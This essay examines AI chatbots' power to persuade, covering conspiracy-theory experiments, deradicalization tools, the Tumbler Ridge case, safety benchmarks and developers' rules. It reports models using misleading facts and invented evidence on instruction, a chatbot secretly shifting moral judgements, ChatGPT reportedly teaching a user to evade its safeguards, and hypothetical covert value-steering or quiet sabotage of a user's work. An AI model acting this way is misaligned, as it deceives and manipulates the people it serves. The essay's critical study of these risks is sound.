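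| Model | Change in belief when it argued for the theory | Change when it argued against |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to be truthful | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

In the first two experiments, GPT-4o was about as good at promoting the theories as at refuting them, and the differences could easily be due to chance. Removing its safeguards hardly mattered, because the standard version promoted the theory in 97 percent of conversations anyway.

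In the third experiment, the researchers told the model to use only accurate and truthful arguments. It remained about as effective at arguing against the theories, but its effect when arguing for them fell by about 60 percent. This was partly because in 15 percent of the conversations it did not promote the theory as instructed, and often argued against it instead. Belief fell by 14.4 points on average in those conversations. The overall rise of 4.6 points includes them, so belief must have risen by roughly 8 points where the model did argue for the theory.

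The AI achieved this mostly with true statements. Only about 6 percent of its checkable claims for the theories were clearly false, but it could pick suggestive facts and leave out the context, a practice psychologists call paltering. Someone who checked such a conversation line by line might find little to correct, so they would also need to judge whether the facts, taken together, support the conclusion.

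In the fourth experiment, the researchers let four of the most advanced models at the time invent evidence. Claude, Gemini and Grok usually did as instructed. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theories it was told to promote, and belief fell by 14.0 points among the people it was supposed to convince. So a developer can build a capable model that resists such instructions.

A government that judged a chatbot only by how far it moved people's beliefs could therefore score a version that lied as highly as an honest one. Asking users for their opinion would not catch the problem either. In the first two experiments, people rated the arguments for a conspiracy theory as stronger than the arguments against one, and found the model that promoted the theory more collaborative.

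The truth did have some advantages. In the first experiment, 16 percent of people changed their belief by at least 40 points when the model argued against their theory, compared with 7 percent when it argued in favor. In the fourth, participants also drafted a social media post about the theory and said how likely they were to post it. Arguments against the theory reduced the share who would post in support of it by 24 percentage points, while arguments in favor raised it by less than 9 points with every model. People may be more careful about what they say in public than about what they privately believe. Corrections also left people less convinced than they had been at the start, but the researchers gave the correction immediately and told people that the AI had misled them, which a propagandist would not do.

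### Facts and values as targets

Evidence can count against a conspiracy theory, but how warmly to feel toward political opponents and whether to see immigrants as part of "us" are partly questions of values. Two experiments from 2026 tried to influence these kinds of attitudes.

In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (Kim, Seckin and colleagues, 2026), 1,983 Democrats and Republicans discussed a political issue with a chatbot that presented itself as a supporter of one of the parties and either agreed or disagreed with them. The comparison group talked to a chatbot from their own party that agreed with them. Relative to that group, talking to a chatbot from the other party that agreed with them reduced the gap between how warmly participants felt toward their own party and toward the other by 5.3 points, or about 11 percent. Talking to a chatbot from their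 own party that disagreed with them reduced the gap by 3.1 points, mainly by making them feel colder toward their own side, which not everyone would consider an improvement. Participants did not change their own positions on the issue, and almost all the effects had disappeared a month later.

After talking to the agreeable opponent, people thought the other party's views on the issue were 11 points closer to their own. This result is troubling, though it sounds desirable, because the researchers had invented the opponent, so the conversation was no evidence of what real members of that party think. The participants had at least signed up for a study, unlike the Reddit users in the Zurich experiment.

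In *Can Conversational AI loosen Us-Versus-Them Boundaries?*, Jeboda, Dovidio and Kunst (2026) had GPT-4o talk to 658 white Americans about immigrants from Latin America. With some participants, the model presented the immigrants as fellow Americans, or as both Latin American and American. These participants were then more willing to act on the immigrants' behalf than those who had discussed technology, but the conversations had no significant direct effect on their actions or their beliefs about diversity. The researchers also had the model emphasize to other participants how separate and different immigrants are, to test whether someone could use the same method to divide people.

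These results do not prove that values are harder to change than factual beliefs. The experiments had different aims and measures, and other studies have found that AI conversations can change support for presidential candidates. Factual beliefs and feelings can also change together. *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories* (Rabb, Levontin and colleagues) studied 1,224 Americans who believed such theories, which are about as close to extremist ideas as this research has come. Their belief fell, and those who had viewed Jews unfavorably came to view them more favorably.

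The distinction between facts and values matters more for safeguards. Telling GPT-4o to be truthful weakened its case for the conspiracy theories because most of them were false, and good evidence for a false claim is scarce. The instruction has no similar effect when people disagree about how many immigrants a country should admit. A perfectly truthful chatbot could argue for more because refugees need safety, or for fewer because some residents want their town to stay as it is, so the person who writes its instructions decides which values it promotes.

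### From survey-takers to extremists

Nearly everyone in these experiments was an ordinary American who takes online surveys, usually for money. They had agreed to talk and had a reason to finish, yet 32 people quit the debunking conversation about the Trump shooting, compared with 3 in the pets group, which was half as large. A committed extremist can quit at any time, and his friends will have counterarguments ready the next day. The experiments also did not test how to get people to start a conversation, the step at which online programs lose almost everyone.

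Suspicion would be another obstacle. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* describes an experiment that used ChatGPT to try to correct people's misconceptions about economics. ChatGPT was less persuasive when people saw it as politically biased. A neo-Nazi would presumably see a government's chatbot that way from the start.

Kevin Blasiak, a researcher in Vienna, is working with organizations that prevent violence to find out how a chatbot could help them. In *The Exploration of Dialogue-Based AI Interventions in P/CVE*, Blasiak (2026) writes that chatbots remain largely untested in preventing extremism, though results in mental health care are promising. A conversation can last longer than a click on an advert, build some trust and prepare a person to contact a counselor. He would limit chatbots to early, low-risk cases and provide a way to bring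 in a human when necessary.

The practitioners in his workshops all agreed that chatbots should support human relationships, not replace them. They have a professional interest in that answer, but they also know how fragile a client's trust is. They warned against covert or pushy use, which people could experience as manipulation or surveillance. Someone who thinks he is confiding in a person and then learns it was an AI might never ask for help again. They also wanted to know who would run such a system and what would happen to the things people told it. They could not say when a chatbot should step in, because prevention workers in different regions disagree about that.

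Hiding the fact that people are talking to an AI seems to have little benefit. Participants in the 2024 study were told they were talking to an AI, and their belief still fell by a fifth. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, found that the conversations also work when people think the AI is human, so the effect does not depend on special respect for machines. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, concluded that chatbots succeed despite people knowing they are AI. That suggests disclosure may make chatbots somewhat less persuasive, though still effective.

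Researchers could test an openly labeled chatbot on people who click an advert like Moonshot's. A random half would get the usual page with a counselor's contact details, and the other half would first get the chatbot, which would disclose who ran it and whether anyone would read the messages. The researchers would then count how many people in each half contacted the counselor. In Facebook's redirection pilot, about 1 percent of those who clicked went on to a conversation. Detecting a doubling of that rate would require about 2,100 people in each half, which would take most of a year at the pilot's pace.

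## Platforms and AI developers as counter-extremism actors

The people who debated conspiracy theories with a chatbot in Costello's experiments had signed up for a study, whereas someone who reveals extremist views to ChatGPT is usually using it for another purpose. Suppose a man chatting about his job tells a chatbot that only a race war can save his country. The company that runs the chatbot has five main responses, which it can combine.

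| Response | What happens to the user | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse to continue | He gets no answer and may not learn why. | He switches to a less careful chatbot. |
| Argue | The chatbot tries to change his mind, which he did not ask for. | He feels lectured, or wins the argument. |
| Refer him to a service | He gets contact details, which he can ignore. | The service has no room or no experience with extremists. |
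| Ban him | He loses his account and any work he kept there. | He opens another account, and nobody has helped him. |
| Report him to the police | Officers may question him, search his home and keep a record. | He was only venting. |

Only arguing with him and referring him are attempts to change his beliefs. He will notice a refusal or a ban at once, but he may learn about a report to the police only when officers come to his door. A ban leaves the company unable to monitor someone it has just judged dangerous, though it may look like a sensible compromise between talking to him and calling the police.

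### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

In February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, most of them at a school. OpenAI then disclosed that it had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025 without telling the police. It had done so despite recommendations from its safety team, according to Windeler and Rice's *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?* OpenAI reported accounts only if they posed a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others, and it had decided that this one did not. The attacker also had a second account, ASIS International reports. In September 2026, Vennavally-Rao's *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* described an American journalist's finding that ChatGPT had taught the attacker how to get around its safeguards.

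The Canadian government threatened to intervene against OpenAI within weeks of the shooting. In June it introduced Bill C-34, which would require chatbot companies to act "responsibly" and have crisis protocols for conversations about self-harm, suicide or violence. The founder of a Canadian AI safety group called it an important first step but said its effectiveness depended on the details, according to The Canadian Press' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* (2026).

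Families had by then sued OpenAI in California, as AFP's *Canada province preparing lawsuit against OpenAI over school shooting* (2026) reports, and British Columbia sued the company in September. Owen's *B.C. sues OpenAI* (2026) quotes the province's assertion that "one telephone call to the RCMP", Canada's national police force, "could have prevented the tragedy".

A call to the police in June 2025 would have given them about eight months to act, so the claim is plausible. But a report won't always prevent an attack. Axel Rudakubana was referred to Prevent three times before he killed three girls in Southport in 2024.

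The word "imminent" was probably the worst part of OpenAI's threshold, because attackers can prepare for a long time. In Finland, a 16-year-old spent months using a chatbot to refine a manifesto and a plan before stabbing three classmates in May 2025, according to ASIS International. A company could drop the word and still require evidence of a plan, a target or an attempt to get weapons. It would then make more reports, but about preparations for violence rather than opinions. OpenAI has since told the Canadian government that it has loosened its criteria.

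### ThroughLine's plan for referrals

ThroughLine, a New Zealand startup, already helps OpenAI, Anthropic and Google respond to users in other kinds of crisis. When one of their chatbots detects signs of self-harm, domestic violence or an eating disorder, the system sends the user to ThroughLine, which finds a suitable service nearby. The company constantly checks its network of 1,600 helplines in 180 countries. Its founder, former youth worker Elliot Taylor, runs it from home.

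Reuters' *Crisis contractor for OpenAI, Anthropic eyes a move to combat extremism* (April 2026) describes Taylor's plan to extend ThroughLine's crisis support to violent extremism. As with the other crises, a developer's system would first have to flag the user. ThroughLine would then probably combine a chatbot trained to respond to people who show signs of extremism with a referral to a real-world mental health service. Taylor said his team was working with experts on the chatbot's training and not relying on the generic data used to train ordinary models. ThroughLine was also discussing guidance with the Christchurch Call, an initiative against online extremism that governments and companies set up after a terrorist murdered 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in 2019.

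At that point ThroughLine was still testing the tool and had set no release date. The OECD incident monitor entry *New Zealand Develops AI Tool to Redirect Extremist Users to Deradicalization Support* (2026) also describes it as in testing. Reuters opened its story by reporting that extremist users of ChatGPT "will be directed" to this support, but Taylor was more tentative, calling it "something that we'd like to move toward". OpenAI confirmed only that it worked with ThroughLine. An adviser to the Christchurch Call hoped to offer the product to gaming forum moderators and parents too.

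Taylor's best argument for the tool is that people tell chatbots things they are too embarrassed to tell a person, and if the chatbot shuts down the conversation, "no one knows that happened" and the person may still have no support. Reuters adds that a 2025 New York University study found that heavier moderation had pushed sympathizers of militant groups to less regulated services such as Telegram. Mitts had found much the same after counter-extremism events in American towns.

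A referral is also easy to justify, because the user can ignore it. Many probably would, judging by how few people reached a counselor through Facebook's notices. Those who accept may not get suitable help. A volunteer skilled with suicidal callers may not know how to help a lonely man who talks mostly about Jews, and specialists such as EXIT-Deutschland can take few new clients.

Taylor had not decided whether ThroughLine would alert the authorities about dangerous users. He said the decision would take into account the risk that an alert makes someone escalate. ThroughLine ought to settle this before the launch, because users can't sensibly decide what to confide without knowing who might read it. The chatbot could disclose the rule in its first message. Some users would then hold back, but anyone who later learned that ThroughLine had reported them without warning would have good reason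 never to trust a counselor again.

### Tests of how chatbots handle a grievance

A chatbot will often talk with someone whose motivation to do harm is still developing long before any system flags him. The Christchurch Call Foundation and the Canadian nonprofit Digital Public Square built a benchmark called Elevate to test how chatbots behave in such conversations. Mackenzie Rice, an adviser at the foundation, told Jankowicz in an interview for *Can AI Chatbots Push Someone Toward Violence?* (2026) that earlier safety tests had concentrated on practical help with attacks, propaganda and weapons. Elevate instead examines how the chatbot affects the person.

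The evaluation used scenarios, which are messages that a person vulnerable to radicalization might send. The scenarios were based on open-source research and checked by a panel that included practitioners who work with people leaving violent extremism. An AI system then played the user in a conversation of several turns with each of 11 chatbots. Testing longer conversations matters because safeguards can weaken as a conversation goes on.

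The scenarios are of two kinds. In "exploration" scenarios, the user wants information, and the chatbot must notice risks that call for refusing or leaving something out. In "expression" scenarios, the user airs a grievance, and the chatbot must avoid escalating it. Judges then score each conversation against criteria developed in workshops with governments, researchers, civil society groups and platforms. The baseline criterion is that a chatbot must not escalate the user's ideology, for example by endorsing it.

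A chatbot fails a scenario if a majority of the judges fail it. Rice chose a majority rule over unanimity because people disagree about what counts as harm when nobody has mentioned an attack. The rule is reasonable, but it hides how close the decision was. With five judges, a 3–2 vote to fail the chatbot would count the same as a 5–0 vote, even though two experts thought it had done nothing wrong. Publishing the splits would help developers decide which failures to fix first and which to dispute.

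A chatbot could also meet the baseline criterion by refusing to discuss anything sensitive, since a conversation that has ended can't escalate. A fair comparison would therefore include harmless users, such as a student writing about ISIS or a nonviolent man furious about immigration policy, and count how often each chatbot turns them away. Axios' *New Zealand's Ardern drafts AI in the fight against extremist content* (2023) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic joined the Christchurch Call in 2023, so a smaller concern about the workshops is that the community that shaped the criteria includes companies whose products such a benchmark is meant to judge.

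ISD, a research organization that studies extremism, had published a similar test in July in *Radicalisation in closed loops* (2026), scoring 180 replies from each of ten systems. *Inside the Chatbot Extremism Loop*, a summary of the study, reports that 162 of the 180 replies from Arya, a chatbot from the social network Gab, were higher-risk, compared with about one in 30 for mainstream systems. Companion chatbots, which are designed to create intimacy, were more likely to validate the user's feelings without questioning them.

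The mainstream systems also got somewhat worse as conversations continued, with their average risk score rising from 1.6 to 2.1. The exception was Anthropic's Claude, which ISD calls "the only model to consistently de-escalate conversations". In both tests, the judges scored the chatbot's words. A calm, well-judged reply may still leave a real user as angry as before, so neither test can establish that a chatbot makes violence less likely.

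Results like these also go out of date quickly. *Online Harms AI Audit* (Steel, Owen and Bridgman, 2026), which tested how chatbots handle the harms that Bill C-34 covers, found that one update to Google's Gemini left its overall failure rate about the same but made it safer against some harms and less safe against others. A developer would have to repeat the tests after every update.

### The developers' own rules on influence

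OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document describing how the company wants its models to behave. In versions from 2025, OpenAI told the assistant not to steer users "in pursuit of an agenda of its own", and counted leaving out viewpoints as a form of steering. But it also told the assistant to try to prevent radicalization to violence. If a user supported an extremist ideology without promoting violence, the assistant was supposed to redirect them and address the emotional and social factors behind their views.

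That second rule amounts to a program that users did not request, and like Prevent since 2011, it reaches people who have never supported violence. It is much milder than Prevent because it involves no police check and the user can close the window. However, few of the people the rule applies to have probably read it.

In October 2026 OpenAI reorganized the Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. It explained in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that more capable models need judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. Judgment should help with unusual conversations, such as one with a frightened teenager who has joined a violent group and wants to leave. But relying on judgment also makes it harder for users to predict when the model will treat their politics as a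 problem.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, bars Claude from influencing people in ways that "exploit psychological weaknesses or otherwise bypass someone's rational agency". Claude may appeal to emotions only where this is accurate and relevant. The constitution adds that if Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, "something has likely gone wrong". By default, Claude should not volunteer opinions on "hot-button issues", but it should state clear facts plainly even when they are unwelcome to some.

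This is close to Ratoff's right to form attitudes in light of reasons. Under such a rule, Claude could tell a neo-Nazi that Jews do not secretly run governments and explain how historians know, but it could not exploit his loneliness to get him to agree. The disclosure test would also have ruled out the Home Office's Help for Syria campaign.

Both documents describe how a model should behave in a conversation, but they give users little protection against what the company's staff may do with the conversation afterwards. How staff handled the conversations was the central issue in the case of the Tumbler Ridge attacker's account.

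### What gives a company the right

British officials must apply a published definition when they call someone an extremist, and Salman Butt was able to take the government to court over it. But a company chooses its own definition and can change it at any time. Annenberg School for Communication's *AI Platforms Are Inconsistent in Detecting Hate Speech* describes a large comparison of AI models, which found that they judge hateful content inconsistently. Yphtach Lelkes, one of the two researchers, called technology companies "the de facto arbiters" of permissible speech and complained that they have no consistent standard. One company could therefore flag a person for a sentence that another company ignores.

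Companies usually keep their detection rules secret, which is reasonable because a list of trigger phrases would help dangerous people avoid detection. But this doesn't justify hiding the standards they enforce. A company can say that it reports users who describe a plan to hurt someone, and still keep secret how it finds them. An outside auditor could read a sample of flagged conversations, with names removed, and publish how often the company broke its own rule.

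Getting information out of a company can take a long time. British Columbia's privacy commissioner ordered OpenAI to produce documents for an investigation connected with the Tumbler Ridge shooting. In October 2026, more than eight months after the attack, OpenAI asked a court to review the order, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). OpenAI is entitled to do that, but a banned user who wants to know what he did wrong has far fewer options, often just a form on a website.

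Government pressure makes this worse. Users can challenge a law that orders a company to ban them, but if a minister threatens the company and it then bans them under its own terms of service, they have nothing to challenge, and the minister can deny having decided anything. Canada had a good reason to threaten OpenAI, but a government could use the same method against its critics. Bill C-34 is a better approach because Parliament has to debate it in public. The Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026) also sets out how the bill bears on the rights in Canada's constitution, and governments don't publish such statements for private threats.

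A company's one strong reply is that its chatbot has to answer somehow. If a man asks whether a race war would be justified, agreeing, disagreeing and changing the subject might all influence him. Howard's argument suggests that somebody ought to disagree, and late at night the chatbot may be the only one there. This is a good reason for the chatbot to answer the question honestly, but not for it to bring up his politics days later when he asks for a recipe.

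Companies can also point out that users are free to leave. Nobody has a right to a ChatGPT account, and a bookshop can refuse to stock *The Turner Diaries*. But leaving would not help much if most leading developers used the same contractor and criteria, as they might if ThroughLine's tool succeeds. It may also be worse for everyone else if the man moves to Arya. And closing his account would not undo a report to the police.

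The last reply is that a company may be liable for doing nothing. The lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge have not yet established that it is. If they succeed, companies will have a good reason to report people who seem to be planning an attack, but much less reason to try to change anyone's values, because British Columbia's complaint is that OpenAI failed to call the police.

Liability could also lead companies to report too many people, as fear of blame seems to do in British schools, and a chatbot company could wrongly report far more people than a school could. A harmless person who is visited by the police may never find out who reported them. A law that penalizes companies for failing to report should therefore also require them to tell people they were reported once the police have closed the case, and let those people claim damages if the company broke its own published standard.

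## Whether the justification covers AI systems that target other values

A chatbot that argues with a man who wants a race war does roughly what a deradicalization mentor does. The same chatbot could also work against greed, meat eating or opposition to abortion, and its defenders could point out that society already pays people to change neo-Nazis' values. The comparison matters most for a self-directed AI, which chooses the values it works against and does so without the user asking it to.

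### The argument by analogy

The defense has five steps:

1. Society accepts gentle programs that change extremists' values.
2. It accepts them because the values are bad and the methods are gentle.
3. People hold many other bad values.
4. An AI could change those values just as gently.
5. An AI may therefore try to change them, even if nobody asks it to.

Society accepts such programs (step 1), though not as fully as the argument requires. Exit programs have wide support, but Prevent has attracted lawsuits and calls for its abolition. Wide acceptance also doesn't make a practice right.

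The argument goes wrong at step 2. Exit Sweden's work with Stefan is acceptable partly because his values were bad and its methods were gentle, but also because he had asked for help, knew who was helping him and could stop whenever he liked. Help for Syria had a good aim and gentle methods, since nobody had to read its leaflets, but the government still did wrong by hiding its part in the campaign.

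People do hold many other bad values (step 3), but they disagree about which values are bad. Unlike a program against "bad values" in general, a program against extremism can limit its target to support for violence, which people of almost every political persuasion reject.

An AI can probably change values just by talking (step 4). Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, had 124 people judge 20 moral dilemmas and, a week later, discuss them with one of two chatbots. One chatbot reasoned that some acts are wrong whatever their results, and the other that the right act produces the most well-being. Each group moved toward its chatbot's theory and was still closer to it two weeks later. People judged the same dilemmas each time, so some may have remembered their earlier verdicts. In a second experiment, the conversations also affected people's views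 of real policies.

These two theories often contradict each other, yet the researchers could move people toward either. So an AI's success in changing someone's values is not evidence that the new values are better.

So step 5 does not follow. At most, an AI, like any person, may argue openly with someone who is free to ignore the argument.

### What an AI keeps and what it loses

The six questions that matter most for a program's legitimacy show how far a self-directed AI differs from the programs it resembles.

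| Question | Exit program | Mentoring after a referral | Redirection | Self-directed AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who asked for it? | Normally the client | A teacher, relative or official | Nobody; the searcher wanted something else | Nobody; the user wanted something else |
| Who is targeted? | People who want to leave a movement | Someone whom others consider at risk | Anyone who searches for certain terms | Anyone whose values the AI disfavors |
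| By what method? | Protection, practical help and argument | Conversation and practical help | An advert that leads to videos or a helpline | Conversation, and the choice of what to suggest or leave out |
| By whom? | A charity or a state agency | A mentor whom officials choose | A company or platform, sometimes with public money | One AI system, which its developer trained |
| How openly? | The client knows the aim | The client usually knows the aim, but officials collect information first | Some adverts are ambiguous, others clearly labeled | As openly as the AI or its developer chooses |
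| Is refusal free? | Usually | Officially, though the police may follow up | Yes, the searcher can ignore the advert | Only if the user notices |

A self-directed AI can keep some of what makes these programs acceptable. If it argues honestly, it gives people reasons they can examine and reject. Unlike Channel, it need not start with a police check. It can also appeal to harm prevention, but only where the value it targets makes someone likely to hurt others.

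An AI system that targets other values lacks the best justification for an exit program, which is that the client asked for it. It also lacks any limit on its targets that an outsider could check. Moonshot's staff chose the keywords for their adverts and can be held accountable for them, but if an AI picks its own targets, even its developer may not know what they are.

Redirection is the closest match to AI systems that target other values, because nobody requests it either. But redirection is tolerable mainly because people can ignore an unwanted Moonshot advert in a few seconds. By contrast, many people talk to the same chatbot every day about their work, health and marriage.

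### Why some philosophers want AI to steer

When someone asks a chatbot for a dinner idea, it has to suggest something, and suggesting beef makes the person a little more likely to eat it. In *AI's Innate Bias Against Animals* (Nautilus, 2025), the philosopher Peter Singer and his coauthor Tse Yip Fai complain that chatbots will supply recipes for any animal except cats and dogs. They estimate that humans raise and kill more than 200 billion vertebrates a year. They consider it ethically problematic if AI systems do not "try to tilt the balance to some degree", though they don't want a household robot to force a family to eat vegan meals, partly because the family would soon replace it.

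No adviser is neutral. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) review research showing that people form many of their preferences while they choose, act and use tools. They conclude that AI developers cannot avoid shaping what users want and should govern how this happens. They also point out that schools deliberately teach tolerance and that health campaigns try to make smoking less attractive. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) reports that talking with language models temporarily shifts people's priorities toward values with a personal focus.

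Chatbots always have some influence on people's values, but that doesn't entitle developers to choose its direction. A teacher can't help affecting her pupils' politics, yet parents would still object if she planned her lessons to win votes for a party. Because some influence is unavoidable, developers have good reason to measure it and correct it where it is lopsided.

Hewitt, Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *DeliberationBench*, propose a way to assess models' influence on people's opinions without first agreeing on the right answers. They compare it with the effect of deliberative polls, in which a representative group of citizens reads balanced material, questions competing experts and discusses an issue, and researchers record how opinions change. Hewitt and colleagues had 4,088 Americans talk to one of six leading models, most of them about policies from earlier polls and the rest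 about travel. About 44 percent of those who discussed policy said that the conversation had changed their views, although the models were only meant to discuss the issues. On average, opinions tended to move in the same direction as in the polls.

That result is reassuring, but a chatbot could move people in the same direction by deceiving them, and Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that the mechanisms may differ. The polls also narrowed the gap between Democrats and Republicans, while the chatbots did not. Still, comparing changes with those a fair process produces is better than telling developers to leave everyone's views alone. As Cosmos Institute's *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?* points out, a model rewarded for leaving views alone might keep people from changing their minds even when they want to.

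Supporters of steering can add that honest argument respects people and that staying silent can leave others to be harmed. If Howard is right that a bystander has a duty to talk Lenny out of murder, it would be odd to forbid a chatbot to try. But Mitchell and Douglas hold that rational persuasion can be wrong in more situations than philosophers have recognized, and that this is especially likely online. An hour of honest argument about religion from a stranger on a train is tolerable, but an assistant that a person needs for work could make the same argument every morning.

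Forethought, a nonprofit that studies the transition to advanced AI, makes a more cautious proposal in *AI should be a good citizen, not just a good assistant*. It recommends that AI systems sometimes act for society's benefit without being asked, and "gently steer users in a prosocial direction". Under the proposal, the direction must be uncontroversial, so an AI should not try to expand or restrict access to abortion. Developers would also have to publish these tendencies and rank them below rules against deception, and the AI would have to answer honestly when users ask about them.

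These conditions rule out most of what is frightening about a self-directed AI, but they also leave fairly little room for steering people's values. Forethought's examples are human professionals, such as a city planner who raises flood risk without being asked and a financial adviser who mentions that a client could leave money to charity. An AI that copied the planner would hardly be changing anyone's values, since the people paying for a housing development presumably don't want it to flood. Mentioning charity comes closer to changing a value, but the client hears the suggestion and can reject it.

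Deciding what counts as uncontroversial is difficult. Forethought suggests asking what all users would want from AI in every situation, including when other people are using it. Nobody has asked users this, so for now a developer would have to guess, and people tend to overestimate how many others agree with them.

### Why an AI makes a poor judge of other people's values

Will MacAskill of Forethought told the 80,000 Hours podcast that a handful of companies currently decide how AI systems use their discretion. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, added that a handful of people inside those companies might be making the decision. Wiblin also said that the idea of a model weighing a request against its own plan to improve the user gives many people "the creeps". MacAskill does not want AI to promote a particular moral theory.

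British voters can replace the government that runs Prevent, and judges have struck down part of its guidance. Users have no comparable influence over which values an AI system targets, and people outside the countries where developers work have even less influence. Some of the violence prevention workers whom Blasiak consulted worried that chatbots built on the norms of Global North institutions would impose those norms on everyone else.

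A hypothetical example shows how much one decision could matter. Suppose a chatbot has one billion users, 20 percent of them hold a view that it works against, and it persuades 5 percent of that group. It would change 10 million people's minds. Channel would need about 13,000 years to work with that many people at the rate people consented to its help in the year to March 2025. The share persuaded could be much lower, because these users never asked to discuss the subject, but even 0.1 percent would be 200,000 people.

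An AI's mistake would spread just as far. Suppose 1,000 mentors each have a 10 percent chance of wrongly condemning a harmless opinion. If they judge independently, about 100 will steer their clients the wrong way, and the other 900 can point out the mistake. A single AI with the same chance of error would mislead as many people on average, but it would mislead either everyone or no one. If it were wrong, it would also leave fewer people who held the right view and could correct it.

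Competition between developers may not prevent this. Hewitt and colleagues tested six models from six companies. Users liked some much better than others, but the models affected opinions in very similar ways, with no significant overall differences. If models share blind spots, a person who asks a second chatbot is not getting an independent opinion.

People also don't seem to want this kind of help. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), 18 percent of respondents opposed AI trying to influence users, making it the most disliked trait. That is far from a majority, though others may not have thought to mention it. Respondents who worried about bias complained of opposing kinds, including "woke/liberal" and "white male eurocentric" viewpoints.

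Some users might never notice the influence. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), 53 people rated how immoral various acts were, from 1 to 9, and then discussed some of them with a chatbot that had secret instructions to change their ratings. The chatbot argued for leniency on acts people had judged harshly, and the average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0. It argued for strictness on acts they had judged mildly, and the average rose from 3.2 to 4.4. Both changes were still there two weeks later.

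The study is small, and the chatbot always pushed ratings toward the middle of the scale, where extreme ratings tend to drift anyway. Teng and colleagues report that further analysis ruled out this drift as the explanation. They also infer that participants did not notice the persuasion, because participants found this chatbot and a neutral one about equally likable and convincing. Asking participants directly would have been a better test, since people can like someone they know is trying to persuade them.

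Safety is another argument against steering. If developers forbid an AI to have any agenda, catching it nudging a minister or an executive is a clear warning that something has gone wrong, but if they allow it to improve people, the same behavior could be a malfunction or the AI working as intended. Forethought accepts that this is a real drawback of its proposal.

### Answering a question and pursuing a hidden aim

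Suppose a man asks a chatbot whether Roma are born criminals. It tells him no, explains what crime figures can and cannot show, and stops when he changes the subject. It may have changed his mind, but he asked the question and knows what it told him.

Now suppose the chatbot says little at the time but remembers the question. Over the next few months, it tries to make him less prejudiced by recommending films with sympathetic Roma characters, picking news stories about discrimination and leaving out a report of a theft. Even if the films are good and the stories are true, he only asked for something to watch, and he can't object to a plan he doesn't know about. On Ratoff's view, the chatbot would also violate his right to form attitudes in light of reasons, because it withholds some of them.

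An AI system can manipulate people even for a good cause. *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) warns that persuasion toward healthier behavior or better learning may still use manipulative means. Researchers cited by El-Sayed and Brown (2024) consider incentives, intent and covertness when they assess whether an AI manipulates people, and a secret program of moral improvement involves at least intent and covertness.

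Asking users afterward would not reliably expose such a plan. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, lists criteria for telling genuine moral learning from an AI's distortion of someone's values. One is that the user has thought about the AI's perspective and feels that the new view is authentically their own. This works for an open conversation, but Varga (2026) argues in *The Counterterrorism Blind Spot* that beliefs formed in long exchanges with a chatbot can feel like the user's own work, because the chatbot repeats the user's language and reasoning. If he is right, the most successful hidden influence would pass this test. His account is a framework rather than an experimental finding, and he has an interest in the problem because he developed a product that monitors such conversations.

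Auditors could look for hidden aims more directly by setting up pairs of accounts that differ only in one early conversation, in which one user expresses a view and the other doesn't. For the next month, both would ask for the same recipes, films and news summaries. If the answers came to differ in ways related to the view, the developer would have to explain why. The explanation might be innocent, such as an algorithm that guesses at people's tastes. But influence can threaten people's autonomy even if nobody intends to manipulate them, as Graff argues about social media in *The Right to One's Own Reasons*, so the developer should correct the difference either way.

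### A gunman, a landlord and a Catholic speaker

If a man tells a chatbot that he has bought a rifle to kill worshippers at a mosque and asks when Friday prayers end, no one needs his consent to try to stop him. The chatbot can argue with him and still respect his reasoning, but preventing harm justifies doing much more. The chatbot can refuse to answer, keep bringing up the people he would kill and urge him to call someone, and the company can report him. Even lying about the time of prayers might be excusable if it saved lives, but refusing to answer works almost as well and doesn't teach users that the chatbot lies.

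This permission covers only the attack, not his other beliefs. If he gives up the plan, the chatbot has no justification for trying to change his religion or his opinion of immigration. Often an AI doesn't need to change anyone's values to prevent an attack. Forethought's *AI character is a big deal* describes an AI that manages a company's logistics and notices a member of a doomsday cult ordering what he needs for a bioweapon. The AI can raise the alarm without speaking to him.

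The second user is a landlord who asks a chatbot for an apartment advert that excludes Roma, because he says they are dirty. He has never supported violence. Although he asked only for an advert, he brought the subject up, so the chatbot can tell him that he is wrong and why. It can also leave out the exclusion to prevent harm, because turning families away hurts them. That reason would apply even if he had no feelings about Roma and had copied the line from a neighbor's advert.

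Harm prevention does not justify a project to rid the landlord of his contempt for Roma, because most people who despise a group never attack anyone. Buchanan's defense of coercion doesn't apply either, since a prejudiced landlord is still competent to run his life. If he returns the next day with a question about his taxes, the chatbot should answer it and leave him to raise the subject of Roma again if he wants to.

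The third user is a Catholic woman preparing a talk on why abortion is wrong, and the chatbot's developer disagrees with her. Her request covers help with the talk and any criticism she asks for. The chatbot can correct a false statistic, as long as it would do the same for a speaker on the other side. It can also mention an objection her audience is likely to raise, as a good editor would. But if it quietly gave her weaker arguments than it could have, it would be sabotaging her work, and she would probably blame herself when the talk went badly.

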